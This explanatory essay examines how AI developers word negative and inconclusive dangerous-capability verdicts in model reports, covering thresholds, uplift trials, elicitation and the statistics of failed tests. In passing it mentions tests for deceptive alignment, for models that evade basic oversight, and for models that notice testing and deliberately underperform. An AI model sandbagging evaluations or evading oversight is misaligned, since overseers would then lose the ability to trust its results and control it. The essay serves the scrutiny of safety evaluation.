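# How dangerous capability reports word negative and inconclusive findings

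## Capability thresholds, tests and verdicts

Before releasing a powerful AI model, developers test whether it could help someone build a weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or automate AI research. They publish the results in a model report, which some call a system card or model card. The report's verdict is the developer's statement of where the model stands relative to a level of dangerous ability that it set in advance. In some verdicts the developer plainly denies that the model has reached that level, and in others it admits only that the evidence does not rule this out.

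Two verdicts from 2026 illustrate the difference between a negative and an inconclusive finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, concludes that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". CB-2 is the company's label for a model that could replace the few specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, states that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" for Astra, a model still in development. Critical is the top level on OpenAI's scale. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

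Taken at face value, Anthropic's sentence means that the model lacks an ability, while OpenAI's describes the state of its evidence and doesn't claim that Astra has the ability. Anthropic added that it held its judgment "with some uncertainty", and it kept extra restrictions on the model's use in biology. It had reached the same negative verdict in June on the predecessor, Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI's inconclusive verdict lasted 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported that further testing had persuaded the company that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the model's release two days later. A negative verdict can therefore involve considerable doubt, and an inconclusive one can become positive within a month. To interpret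 either, it helps to know how developers define the thresholds, what their tests measure and who decides.

### Frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the measures that apply once a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it counted twelve companies that had one. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

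Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability specified beforehand. If a model reaches it, the risk under the existing safeguards has meaningfully increased and the safeguards need to go up a grade. Anthropic calls these grades AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already has its own experts.

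Neither definition gives a number. They use the words "significantly" and "substantially", so no test score marks the threshold, and somebody has to judge whether the help is large enough. Help is usually measured as uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, one level below Critical, uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses those of 2023. The same model could show more uplift on one baseline than on the other.

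Thresholds also change. According to Anthropic's list of policy versions (2026), a complete rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026, and an update in May revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The Mythos 5.1 verdict therefore applies a different threshold (CB-2) from the Opus 4.6 verdict seven months earlier (CBRN-4), although both use the words "does not cross".

### Why developers test stand-ins

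Nobody can run the conclusive experiment of giving the model to a hostile team and seeing whether the team produces a weapon. Even a realistic rehearsal could produce dangerous knowledge. Developers therefore rely on proxy evaluations, which test an easier or safer task in place of the dangerous one.

Some tests only distantly approximate the capability a threshold describes. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote a set of questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, which Anthropic described as "weak proxies" for the development of new bioweapons. Anthropic doesn't run its own tests for nuclear risks; the US National Nuclear Security Administration runs them and shares only high-level results. Cybersecurity tests come closer to what the threshold describes. Testers tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI reported that Astra found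 previously unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. But the threshold covers many critical real-world systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from the few targets its testers tried.

Developers acknowledge the gap between test results and real-world risk, at least in the body of their reports. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model. It also said it had a limited understanding of the people it was worried about, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. A model's failure at an easier task can still be good evidence that it would fail at the harder one, and negative verdicts depend on that inference.

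The inference is only as reliable as the test, and three more terms help explain how a test can mislead. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. It can change results greatly. On a code-optimisation task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set of supporting software, more than double its result with Anthropic's standard set. A helpful-only model is a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers use one because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for inability. Saturation occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, so a far more dangerous model could hardly have scored higher.

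### From a test score to a release

The Opus 4.6 system card, from February 2026, gives enough detail to follow one finding of a virology uplift trial from the test to the release. Anthropic asked doctoral-level experts to write step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte Consulting designed the trial and the scoring rubric. One group used a helpful-only version of the model from earlier in its training, and a control group worked without it. Anthropic inferred from automated tests that this earlier version was about as capable in the relevant respects as the released model.

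The main measure was the number of critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had drawn a line at 1.8. If the assisted group averaged fewer failures than that, the trial would no longer count as grounds for ruling out CBRN-4, meaning for concluding with high confidence that the model lacks the capability. The group averaged 6.6. (A high number is the reassuring one here.)

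The threshold was 4.5 in earlier rounds. Anthropic lowered it after consulting experts, reasoning that the new figure better represents the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. That may well be right, but the change also makes a negative verdict easier to reach. A model whose users averaged three failures would now receive a negative verdict, which it would not have under the old threshold. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which was on the safe side of both thresholds.

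The figure of 6.6 also calls for some caution, because the time allowed for the task differed between models. Groups using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged more failures than groups using its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, which had four days and averaged 5.6. Groups using Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4. Groups with more time therefore had fewer failures, and Anthropic acknowledged that the difference in conditions might explain some of the difference in results. The time limit also matters for the verdict, since a state weapons programme would have much longer than three days.

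Other evidence was mixed. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower bound on all six tasks in a computational biology set, and the company regarded its automated tests for CBRN-4 as largely saturated. In a second trial, with twenty molecular biologists, those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, although expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists who probed the model for dangerous uses found that it sped up research but did not consistently produce new ideas. Because the automated tests could not support a negative verdict, the case for one rested on the two trials and the specialists' opinion.

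The teams that ran the tests then summarised their findings in an internal Capabilities Report. A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised it, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. The report and the critique went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two made the determination. They consider test scores but do not have to follow them, even for tests designed to rule a capability in, meaning to show with high confidence that the model has it.

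Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 "does not cross the CBRN-4 threshold", reasoning that protocols written with its help still contained errors that made them unworkable. It released the model under the ASL-3 standard, whose safeguards are meant to stop misuse and theft by people outside governments. In the same discussion, Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold was "less clear" than it would like and admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty". The verdict alone leaves out this uncertainty and the two judgments that connect it to the figure of 6.6, which are that 1.8 is the right cutoff and that human trials should outweigh a series of automated tests the model had passed.

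### Two ways to be wrong

A verdict can miss a capability that the model has, or announce one that it lacks. The costs fall on different people.

If the developer misses a real capability, it releases the model with safeguards that are too weak. The risk falls on the possible victims of an attack, who had no part in the decision and may never have used the product. The mistake can also stay hidden for a long time, because a model that could help with a weapon looks like any other until somebody uses it that way.

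A false alarm burdens both the developer and users. Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would take roughly 5 to 10% of its employees, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. OpenAI also warned users that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected its filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, to continue to block some harmless requests. Astra turned out not to be a false alarm, but the burdens would have been much the same if it had been.

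So a false alarm quickly and directly hurts the company that writes the verdict, while a miss would mostly hurt outsiders. This gives the company a reason to lean towards "does not cross". But a catastrophe traced to its model could ruin a developer, and OpenAI did announce its doubts about Astra before it had to settle them. Still, the incentive is a good reason for outsiders to care where the lines are and who may move them. If the evidence stays the same, moving a line makes one error rarer only by making the other likelier. For example, lowering the virology line from 4.5 failures to 1.8 makes false alarms rarer and misses likelier. A developer needs better tests to make both rarer.

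### The burden of proof

When a verdict is inconclusive, the developer still has to choose safeguards, and the choice depends on where the framework places the burden of proof. If stronger safeguards apply only after the developer has shown that a model is dangerous, the weaker ones stay in place. The developer must use the stronger ones if the framework requires them until the model has been shown to fall short of the threshold.

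Anthropic's 2025 policy placed the burden on the side of caution. Stronger safeguards were mandatory if a model reached a threshold, and also, in the words Anthropic used to explain its activation of ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that May, "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it. To escape them the company had to make a showing in four parts under version 2.2:

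- a compelling case that it had mapped the likely routes to serious harm
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, with a check that the low scores did not come from faults in the tests
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources could not draw the ability out of a model stripped of its safety training
- an informal forecast of how far further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full assessment

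If it could not show this, Anthropic committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It expected that it might have to do so for some time, with models that it could neither show to be close to a threshold nor clear to its own satisfaction.

Anthropic had only to satisfy itself, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the showing had succeeded, and the policy put no figure on "strong evidence" or "sufficiently far". The Opus 4.6 verdicts show how much room this left. For AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company described itself as in a "gray zone". It denied that the model had crossed the threshold, but it also prepared the written case about the risks of a misaligned model that crossing would have required, so an error in the verdict would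 have made little practical difference. For CBRN-4 it admitted substantial uncertainty and relied on the verdict alone. Had the two officers found the showing inadequate there, Anthropic would have had to meet the next grade of safeguards, ASL-4, whose contents version 2.2 of the policy had left to a future update.

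## The phrases developers use and what each one asserts

The safeguards a developer must apply depend on the verdict it writes, which need not be a plain yes or no. Google released the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has an entry headed "CCL reached?" for each critical capability level (CCL), Google's term for a capability threshold. The answers include "No", "No, but" and "Likely no". For CBRN weapons, Google answered that it needed a more detailed study, and later in the card wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the level.

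Asking what would make each answer false separates claims about the model from descriptions of the evidence. "No" is false if the model has the capability, even if it seemed to fail the tests. "Cannot rule out" describes only what Google's evidence excluded in August 2025, so it remains true even if the model later proves harmless.

A developer can commit itself to even less. OpenAI wrote in its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent* report that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". A company could write that with strong but incomplete evidence or with hardly any, so OpenAI firmly committed itself only to the safeguards.

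Developers sometimes call an assessment "not applicable", which asserts that an earlier verdict still holds. Google reassesses a later version of a model only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relied partly on tests of an earlier version because the final one "did not present a material capability change".

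Sometimes a developer releases a model without publishing a verdict. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a model report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it still had not appeared. Outsiders knew that Google had tested the model but not what it had concluded.

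The table sorts the phrases by what each commits the developer to. The last column gives the consequence under the quoted developer's framework, and the same words may have a different consequence under another company's.

| Type | Example | What the developer asserts | What would show it false | Safeguards that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat negative | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" (Anthropic, September 2026) | The model lacks the ability | Someone gets help at the threshold's level from the model | None beyond the current grade |
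| Negative with a margin | "sufficiently far below" (Anthropic, May 2025) | The model lacks the ability and would still lack it after some improvement | A modest gain from training or elicitation takes the model over the threshold | None beyond the current grade until the next assessment |
| Qualified negative | "Likely no" (Google DeepMind, August 2025) | The model probably lacks the ability | Many such verdicts turn out wrong; one error is not enough | The same as for a flat negative |
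| Non-rule-out | "we cannot rule out" (Google DeepMind, August 2025) | The evidence does not exclude the ability | The developer already had evidence that excluded it | Mitigations, as if the model might be over the threshold |
| Precautionary treatment | "chosen to take a precautionary approach" (OpenAI, July 2025) | Stronger safeguards are in place | The safeguards are missing or weaker than described | Those of the threshold |
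| Early-warning alert | "reaches the alert threshold for this CCL, but not the CCL itself" (Google DeepMind, November 2025) | The model is above a lower line and below the threshold | The test scores are wrong, or the model gives help at the threshold's level | More testing, and mitigations |
| Not applicable | "did not present a material capability change" (Google DeepMind, November 2025) | An earlier verdict covers this version | A full reassessment comes out differently | Those of the earlier verdict |
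| No verdict | "forthcoming" (a Google spokesperson to Fortune, April 2025) | Nothing about the threshold | Nothing could | None that outsiders can check |

Qualified negatives are the hardest findings to hold a developer to. Anthropic gave another when it said that ruling out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 was "less clear" than it would like. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company can fairly reply that it had expressed doubt. The doubt also tends to disappear in summaries. Google answered "Likely no" on whether Deep Think could substantially speed up AI research, but the summary table in the same card lists that level as "CCL not reached", the same label it gives levels about which Google expressed no doubt.

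### Four statements that readers confuse

"We found no evidence" describes the result of a search, so its value depends on how good the search was. Google DeepMind used similar wording about manipulation after a study with 610 participants. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position, and others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, 2.5 Pro, both differed significantly from the flashcards, but Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often, but Google DeepMind "did not see evidence" that this made it more effective. This is a weaker claim than saying the models are equally persuasive, because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference.

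Evidence of absence requires a test that a capable model would probably pass. For cyberattacks, Google worked with an outside firm on such a test, made up of 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages, such as scouting a network, breaking in and moving on to a second target. Its procedure allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 from start to finish. A model that could reliably run such attacks alone would almost certainly have solved some, so this is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not. It is weaker evidence about the threshold, which concerns how much the model helps people, because a skilled attacker could do the steps that the model gets wrong.

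A test is inconclusive if the developer has finished it and the result fits both a safe and a dangerous model. Google DeepMind reported such a result in the Deep Think card, where it wrote that an older set of hacking tasks "cannot rule out" that the model reaches the threshold for helping with major cyberattacks, since people might get significant help with phases of an attack that the tasks leave out. Running the same tasks again would not resolve this, so Google used a second set of challenges built around the skills that real attacks require.

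Some findings are inconclusive because testing hasn't finished. When Google released Deep Think, it had only interim results from its outside testers on CBRN and cyber risks. Testing for deceptive alignment, meaning whether a model could secretly work against the people overseeing it, was "still ongoing". Google nevertheless answered "No" for both deceptive alignment levels based on its internal tests, though the word "No" doesn't show that the answer was provisional.

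Google's CBRN verdict on Deep Think is hard to place between these last two. "More evaluation needed" suggests unfinished work, but Google already had mixed results. In a focused exercise, eight internal and seven external experts judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack. On separate written questions, the model did not consistently get past all the key bottlenecks. The distinction matters for the release decision because a developer can wait for an unfinished test, but waiting doesn't help if the test could not have settled the question. Google released the model with extra safeguards and continued to study it.

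### Google DeepMind's levels and alerts

Google derives each critical capability level from how a model could foreseeably lead to severe harm. The level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to lead to such harm if nobody took measures against it. Google sets an alert threshold below each level to warn that a model may reach the level before the next risk assessment. Under the February 2025 framework, which applied to the Gemini 2.5 models, Google also drew up a response plan when a model reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind wrote that most plans would centre on security measures against model theft and on deployment measures such as filtering and monitoring for misuse.

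Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the gap between the alert threshold and the critical capability level (CCL) as a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of testing will reach the CCL. "Below the alert threshold" is therefore also a prediction about models that do not exist yet. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google can no longer make that prediction, and "CCL not reached" covers only the model it tested. This has been true of Google's cyber verdicts since Gemini 2.5 Pro.

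The alert can be based on evidence other than a score. Deep Think's CBRN alert was based mainly on experts' estimates of how much the model would help an attacker and on its general capabilities. Deciding whether a model has reached the level itself also takes judgment. In the cyber domain, specialists decide after reviewing the test results.

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says its determinations include a safety margin for the limits of its threat models and tests. If it can't exclude that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. Since doubtful cases have their own label, "CCL not reached" should mean that Google could rule the level out with some margin. Google doesn't give the size of that margin in its explanation.

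One of Google's thresholds is defined by what the company cannot rule out. A model reaches the first level for instrumental reasoning if it understands its own situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". By answering "No", Google claims that it can rule this out. It based that answer for Gemini 3 Pro on the model's failures in tests of these skills, where it solved three of eleven challenges on situational awareness and one of four on stealth. The answer would be wrong if the tests were too weak to justify Google's confidence, even if the model is not dangerous.

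### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google's overall verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro was that the model had not reached a critical capability level in any area. This was compatible with the cyber alert the model had set off, but someone who read only the verdict would not have learned of the alert. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of company reports, included both facts in its entry on Google's cyber tests, listing the levels as "unreached" and noting that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, that its next detailed technical report would follow only after the 2.5 series became generally available, which was a further problem because people were already using the preview.

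Deep Think triggered a second alert, for CBRN, and this time Google could not say whether the model had reached the level. It limited what the model would answer, monitored use and closed abusive accounts. Its protections against theft already met the standard its framework required at that level. An internal council reviewed the written argument that these measures were adequate. Google did not publish its threat models, because they might help an attacker. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders cannot check which scenarios the verdict covers. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight documents from four developers, makes the general point that the evidence most important to a decision often stays inside the company.

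In November 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in the Gemini 3 Pro report that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN level, but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". OpenAI also wrote that it could not rule out a capability level for Astra, but it later reached a positive verdict, so the phrase by itself is a poor guide to how a case will turn out. "Confirmed" is an odd word for Google to use, since it had no negative verdict to confirm in August. The sentence also omits what the analysis consisted of.

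Gemini 3 Pro itself did not set off the CBRN alert, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology tests. This does not necessarily mean that it was less dangerous. Google had revised its framework in September, and the thresholds had changed:

- In August, the CBRN level concerned significant help to an attacker with few resources and a substantial increase in their ability to cause mass casualties. In November it concerned uplift to attackers with low or medium resources that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale".
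- The cyber uplift level had required help that cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten or more. The new definition has no such figure and again refers to expected harm.
- For AI research, Google had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and leaves out the example.

Google said the new framework measures real-world harm more directly, whereas the old one focused on capability in isolation. People care about harm, and a model's skill at laboratory protocols is only a rough guide to it. But expected harm at a severe scale is harder to observe than a tenfold fall in costs. An outsider who wanted to refute an August 2025 verdict at least knew what to measure. The November verdicts are harder to refute, even though they use the same words, "CCL not reached".

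The AI research verdict also became firmer without a new kind of argument. In August, Google reasoned that because Deep Think was below the alert threshold for *automating* research, it was also highly likely to be unable to greatly *accelerate* research, and answered "Likely no". In November, it made the same inference about Gemini 3 Pro and answered "No". The definition had also changed. Previously, a model reached the level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and now it does so if it "has been used" that way. Taken literally, the new wording would place almost any newly trained model below the level, whatever it could do. Google did not apply it literally, since it justified its answer by saying what Gemini 3 Pro was not yet capable of.

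The cyber verdict for Gemini 3 Pro was more informative because Google reported both halves of it and the scores behind them. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google reported that this score put the model over the alert threshold, but that 13 new simulated attacks showed it was below the capability level itself. It included the alert in its summary table, which it had not done for Deep Think. Google called the results on the new attacks "preliminary", and firmer results would have been better because no other test placed the model below the level.

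Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Its results table again lists every level as "not reached", but the descriptions beside those words changed. Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information on CBRN weapons, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable information". Google DeepMind judged that this information still lacked novelty and enough detail at critical stages. On a set of AI research tasks, where a score of 1 matches a human-written solution, the average rose from 1.04 to 1.27. Google had called Gemini 3 Pro "substantially below" the alert threshold for AI research but described Gemini 3.1 Pro only as "beneath" it, and the dropped "substantially" may be the best sign in the verdict that the margin was shrinking.

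A table that reads "not reached" for one model after another gives little warning of this kind of change. In a 17 April 2026 update to a post, Google DeepMind (2025) added tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones in certain domains. A model that reaches one triggers an assessment and mitigations in proportion to the risk, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis. A tracked level marks a risk that is already significant, whereas an alert warns that a model may soon reach a critical level. Google DeepMind's revised *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

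Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separately assesses critical and tracked levels for CBRN weapons and for loss of control over AI. It also has a section on whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly, which affects how far any negative result can be trusted. Google put its findings on AI research in the headings. One reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next adds that some components "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The first is worded as a flat negative, but "significant" and "end-to-end" narrow it considerably, so large gains on single steps of the research process would not make it false. It also covers only whether acceleration has happened, and a model might be capable of more than its developer has so far got out of it.

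Argon's report was the newest on a frontier Gemini model in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list when the company last updated the list in early November. Google then released another model in the series, which *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 10 November.

### Scores and risk ratings without a capability verdict

Google's verdicts at least refer to a defined level. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, gave a general judgement instead. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and called them the company's area of highest concern. xAI had not evaluated radiological or nuclear capabilities. It judged its models to pose "a low risk of enabling malicious use" overall, on the grounds that strong international controls on weapons already exist.

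That is a judgment about risk. It could be true of a model with any level of ability if the controls hold, and it would be false if they failed. Its scope is also unclear. xAI makes the argument from weapons controls immediately after admitting that it had not tested for radiological and nuclear risks, where controls on materials are a serious obstacle. The argument is less convincing for biology, where xAI had found the strongest abilities. A comparison with experts does not show whether those abilities are dangerous, because it gives the model's score without a threshold for what is too high.

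A month later, xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that its measures against harmful requests could "curtail a majority of the risk". This claim is about safeguards, and the test behind it measured the model's willingness to assist with serious crimes, not its ability to do so. By April 2026, xAI had a more regular format. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on dual-use capabilities under the company's own framework, with methods and results for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. These are more useful to readers than a bare risk rating, but to reach a verdict, readers would also need to know which result would have changed xAI's decision.

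Amazon concluded in its 2025 evaluation of Nova Premier, its most capable model at the time, that the model was "safe for public release" under the commitments Amazon had made at that year's Paris AI summit. This is a judgment about the release as a whole, so someone could dispute it without disputing any test result, for example by setting a lower limit on acceptable risk. The most serious category in Meta's 2025 framework is for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model could give an attacker everything they need and still fall outside the category if a rival's model gave the same help.

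Some Chinese developers published nothing that could support a verdict. In its July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found no reported biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1 model. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, was much more explicit that month in a risk report on a range of leading models. It set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk, much like Google's alerts and levels. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but for biology and chemistry it could not rule out that most were already in the yellow zone. Being unable to rule out that a model has crossed the warning line is a far milder finding than Google's on Deep Think.

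Government institutes mostly describe ability and leave the verdict to others. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it mainly compared them with American models and found that they lagged behind. A model can lag behind its rivals and still be over a threshold if the rivals are over it too. In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute graded cyber tasks by the human experience they usually require, and reported that a model had for the first time completed tasks that typically require an expert with more than ten years of experience. A developer could use that finding to judge whether a model is over its threshold, but it would still have to say whether the threshold is above or below that expert's level of skill.

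## How a low test score can rule a capability out

To reach a negative verdict, evaluators infer from a model's failure at one task that it would also fail at a more dangerous task they did not test. Suppose a model can't find the mistake in a written laboratory protocol, even with search tools and repeated attempts. It is then very unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through making a virus, because that task is harder and also requires finding mistakes when the beginner's experiments go wrong.

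A high score proves much less than a low one, because a model that finds mistakes in protocols might still be useless to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't measure a microlitre accurately. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* gives an example of each. On difficult biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute, leading models did as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could look up anything online. This left open whether the models could teach a layperson to make a weapon. When FutureHouse, an AI-for-science startup, asked models to troubleshoot protocols, they did far worse than doctoral researchers. The essay treats this low score as a reason for relief.

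A low score is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers made a real effort to help it succeed. The essay acknowledges that FutureHouse let its human experts use tools but did not let the models it tested use them. When SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, the agent appeared to malfunction on two sets of questions. It began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, without its usual long chain of searches and reasoning, and scored below the older model o3. OpenAI reported this apparent fault along with the scores. Without that note, a reader could have taken the low scores as evidence that the agent lacked the capability.

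Testers also have to be careful about which tasks they call easy, because a model that fails a task most people find simple may still manage one that people find hard. A failure rules a capability out only if a model with the dangerous ability would pass the test nearly every time.

A low score on a hard test does not rule a capability out without further argument. The essay proposes a trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. If many people with the mentor succeeded and nobody without one did, it would be hard to deny that the model gives dangerous help, so the trial could rule the capability in. If everyone failed, the participants might have lacked time or persistence, and a real attacker might have more of both.

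### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much each result is worth. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a dangerous capability. A model that has it would fail an easy test only 2% of the time, while a model that lacks it would fail 70% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a failure:

P(capable | fail) = P(fail | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(fail)

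Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be capable and 700 would not. Six of the capable models and 490 of the others would fail the test. Only 6 of the 496 failures would come from capable models, so a failure cuts the probability that a model is capable from 30% to about 1%. Of the 504 models that passed, 294 would be capable, so a pass raises the probability to about 58%, which is worrying but far from conclusive.

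The table repeats the calculation for other invented tests, always starting from 30%.

| Test | Capable models that fail | Incapable models that fail | Probability of capability after a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, thorough elicitation | 2% | 70% | 1% | 58% |
| Easy test that nearly every model passes | 2% | 5% | 15% | 31% |
| Easy test, weak elicitation | 30% | 70% | 16% | 50% |
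| Hard test | 60% | 99% | 21% | 94% |

Once incapable models pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability that the model is capable at about 31%, almost where it started. A failure is weaker evidence too, because incapable models now fail so rarely that flukes by capable models make up a larger share of failures.

Weak elicitation makes negative verdicts in particular less reliable. If poor prompts or missing tools make capable models fail 30% of the time, a model that fails still has a 16% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% in the first row. The score alone would not show which of these probabilities applies.

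The starting probability also matters, and it tends to rise from one generation of models to the next. If it is 60%, a failure on the well-run easy test would lower it to about 4%, while a failure with weak elicitation would lower it only to about 39%. A result that justified a negative verdict on last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's, even if the two models score the same. Simply adding tests does not solve this. A second failure is strong additional evidence if its causes are independent of the first, but it adds almost nothing if the same missing tool explains both.

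### Zero successes and small differences

Even a model that fails every attempt might succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts that is about 14%. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries would fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time, so testers could easily miss it. They would need about 300 straight failures to bring the limit down to 1%. (A handy approximation for the limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts.)

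OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports tests in which the models tried to attack two simulated computer networks. OpenAI ran 16 trials on the easier network and 30 on the harder one, and neither model solved either network unaided. By the formula, 16 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as about 17%, and 30 failures with one as high as about 10%. An attacker whose model succeeded 17% of the time would have almost a 90% chance of at least one success in 12 tries. The result is good evidence that the models could not do this reliably, but weaker evidence that an attacker who kept trying would fail.

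How much a low success rate matters depends on the danger. A failed cyberattack may use up only a few minutes of computing time, though it can also alert the defenders. Laboratory experiments that fail can waste weeks and expensive materials.

A count of zero also leaves out near misses, which are much less reassuring than complete failure at the first step. On the easier network, o4-mini reached every intermediate milestone that OpenAI tracked and failed only at properly exploiting the last flaw. When OpenAI gave o3 and o4-mini partial code for the solution, both solved that network with high accuracy.

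OpenAI's usual margins of error don't help here. The company calculates them by repeatedly resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and it warns that the resulting intervals can be too narrow when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If every attempt failed, resampling can produce only more failures, so the interval has zero width. The method also leaves out much of the uncertainty about how the model would do on other problems. Thirty attempts at one network provide less evidence about that than one attempt at each of thirty networks.

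Comparisons between groups have a similar weakness, because "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". In a hypothetical trial, 8 of 20 novices complete a task using a model, and 4 of 20 complete it using only the internet. The difference is not statistically significant, so a developer could truthfully report that it found no significant uplift, even though the success rate was twice as high with the model. The 95% interval for the model's true effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of roughly 8 percentage points to an increase of more than 40. To rule out dangerous uplift, the developer would have to state beforehand how much uplift would be dangerous and then show that the top of the interval is below that amount.

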